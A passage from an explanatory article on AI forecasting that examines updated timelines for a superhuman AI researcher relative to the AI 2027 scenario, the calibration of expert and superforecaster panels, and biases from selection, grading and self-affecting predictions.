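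The team calculates that an acceleration of 1.7 in overall progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that figure applies only to software research. If growth in compute accounts for half of all progress, as the team has assumed before, a software factor of 1.9 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.45, and an overall factor of 1.7 would require a software factor of 2.4. In February the team had found this same speed-up to be one of the slower measures, running behind the scenario, but within nine months it was well ahead.

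Their model did not predict this. In August, even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, so METR's report could raise it to 50% only if METR were 24 times as likely to publish such findings when the true factor is at least 1.7 as when it is lower. The report is probably not that strong as evidence, since its researchers would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. Someone who fully trusted the model would therefore conclude that METR's estimate was probably too high. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong, and they examine several possible reasons without reaching a firm answer. They may well be right, since the model's settings were largely guesses. If so, the 4% was never a reliable probability,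 and the dates the same model produced in August also deserved less trust.

They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
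| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method produces the earliest date. It throws away at least 96% of the simulated futures and takes the median of the rest. In most of the remaining futures, AI is already about as good as a typical human researcher at choosing experiments. Requiring the simulations to also match a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the date later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the remaining futures.

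The six methods give similar dates, but they are not fully independent. Several use data from Anthropic or its staff, so a flaw in how the company measures its own progress would affect them together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

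### Panels and surveys

Forecasters who give plain numbers have a mixed record too. AI Futures Project compares its own results with a survey of forecasts for 2025. The respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' revenue to be about half of what it turned out to be. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark score, but its revenue forecast was close.

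Earlier panels of forecasters, by contrast, mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier questions) how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. This is only one question, and events given a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. But the error fits a longer pattern. In one comparison, which mixes several definitions of AGI, the median date experts gave for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, and well-calibrated forecasts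 should not drift so far in one direction.

Reviews of public predictions about AGI tend to find the opposite error, in large part because only the predictions with the earliest dates can be checked so far. Suppose ten people each predict a different year for AGI, from 2024 to 2033, and it arrives in 2031. At the end of 2026, a reviewer can check only the predictions for 2024, 2025 and 2026. All three are too early, so the reviewer reports that forecasters overestimate progress. The predictions of 2032 and 2033 are too late, but nobody can know that until 2031. Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026 can be checked before almost everyone else's.

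Questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date avoid this problem, because the score can turn out above or below the forecast and all the answers arrive on the same day. But they cover only tests that already exist. The *AI 2027* team had registered no predictions for several of the benchmarks it now considers most important, because they did not exist when it wrote the scenario.

### Fame, selection and feedback

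People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 story because so much of it came true. Suppose 50 people had written such stories and each had a 5% chance of doing as well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, and readers would remember that one. No one has collected the forgotten stories, so the size of this effect is unknown. A famous forecaster's next prediction is a fairer test. Kokotajlo's next big forecast was *AI 2027*, which people followed from the day it came out. In its first year, it predicted the direction of events well but their speed poorly. That is a good record, though less impressive than the 2021 story suggests.

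Graders introduce a similar bias when they choose which claims to mark. Claims with numbers and dates are easy to check, so they make up most of the scorecards, as the June grader of Aschenbrenner's essay admits. The essay's strategic claims about government and China matter at least as much for deciding what to do, and most of them are still unresolved. A grader can reduce this bias by listing the claims before looking up any outcomes, and two graders working separately can show how much the marks depend on the grader. None of the gradings described here had a second, independent grader.

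Forecasts can also change what they predict. Publishing a benchmark target may lead developers to aim for it, and investors who expect rapid progress pay for the chips that make it possible. A warning can make the predicted outcome less likely if people act on it. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier development, or at least a much slower pace, because they think companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If governments follow that advice and no such AI appears in 2027, counting the forecast as a miss would overlook the warning's possible effect.

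The condition about a deliberate slowdown protects the forecast from that mistake but makes it harder to score. Companies had already paused some training in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. If the AI arrives in early 2028 after a few more pauses, the forecasters could say the condition failed, while their critics could say the pauses were too small to matter. Both sides could prevent this dispute by agreeing now on how many months of halted training would count as a substantial slowdown.
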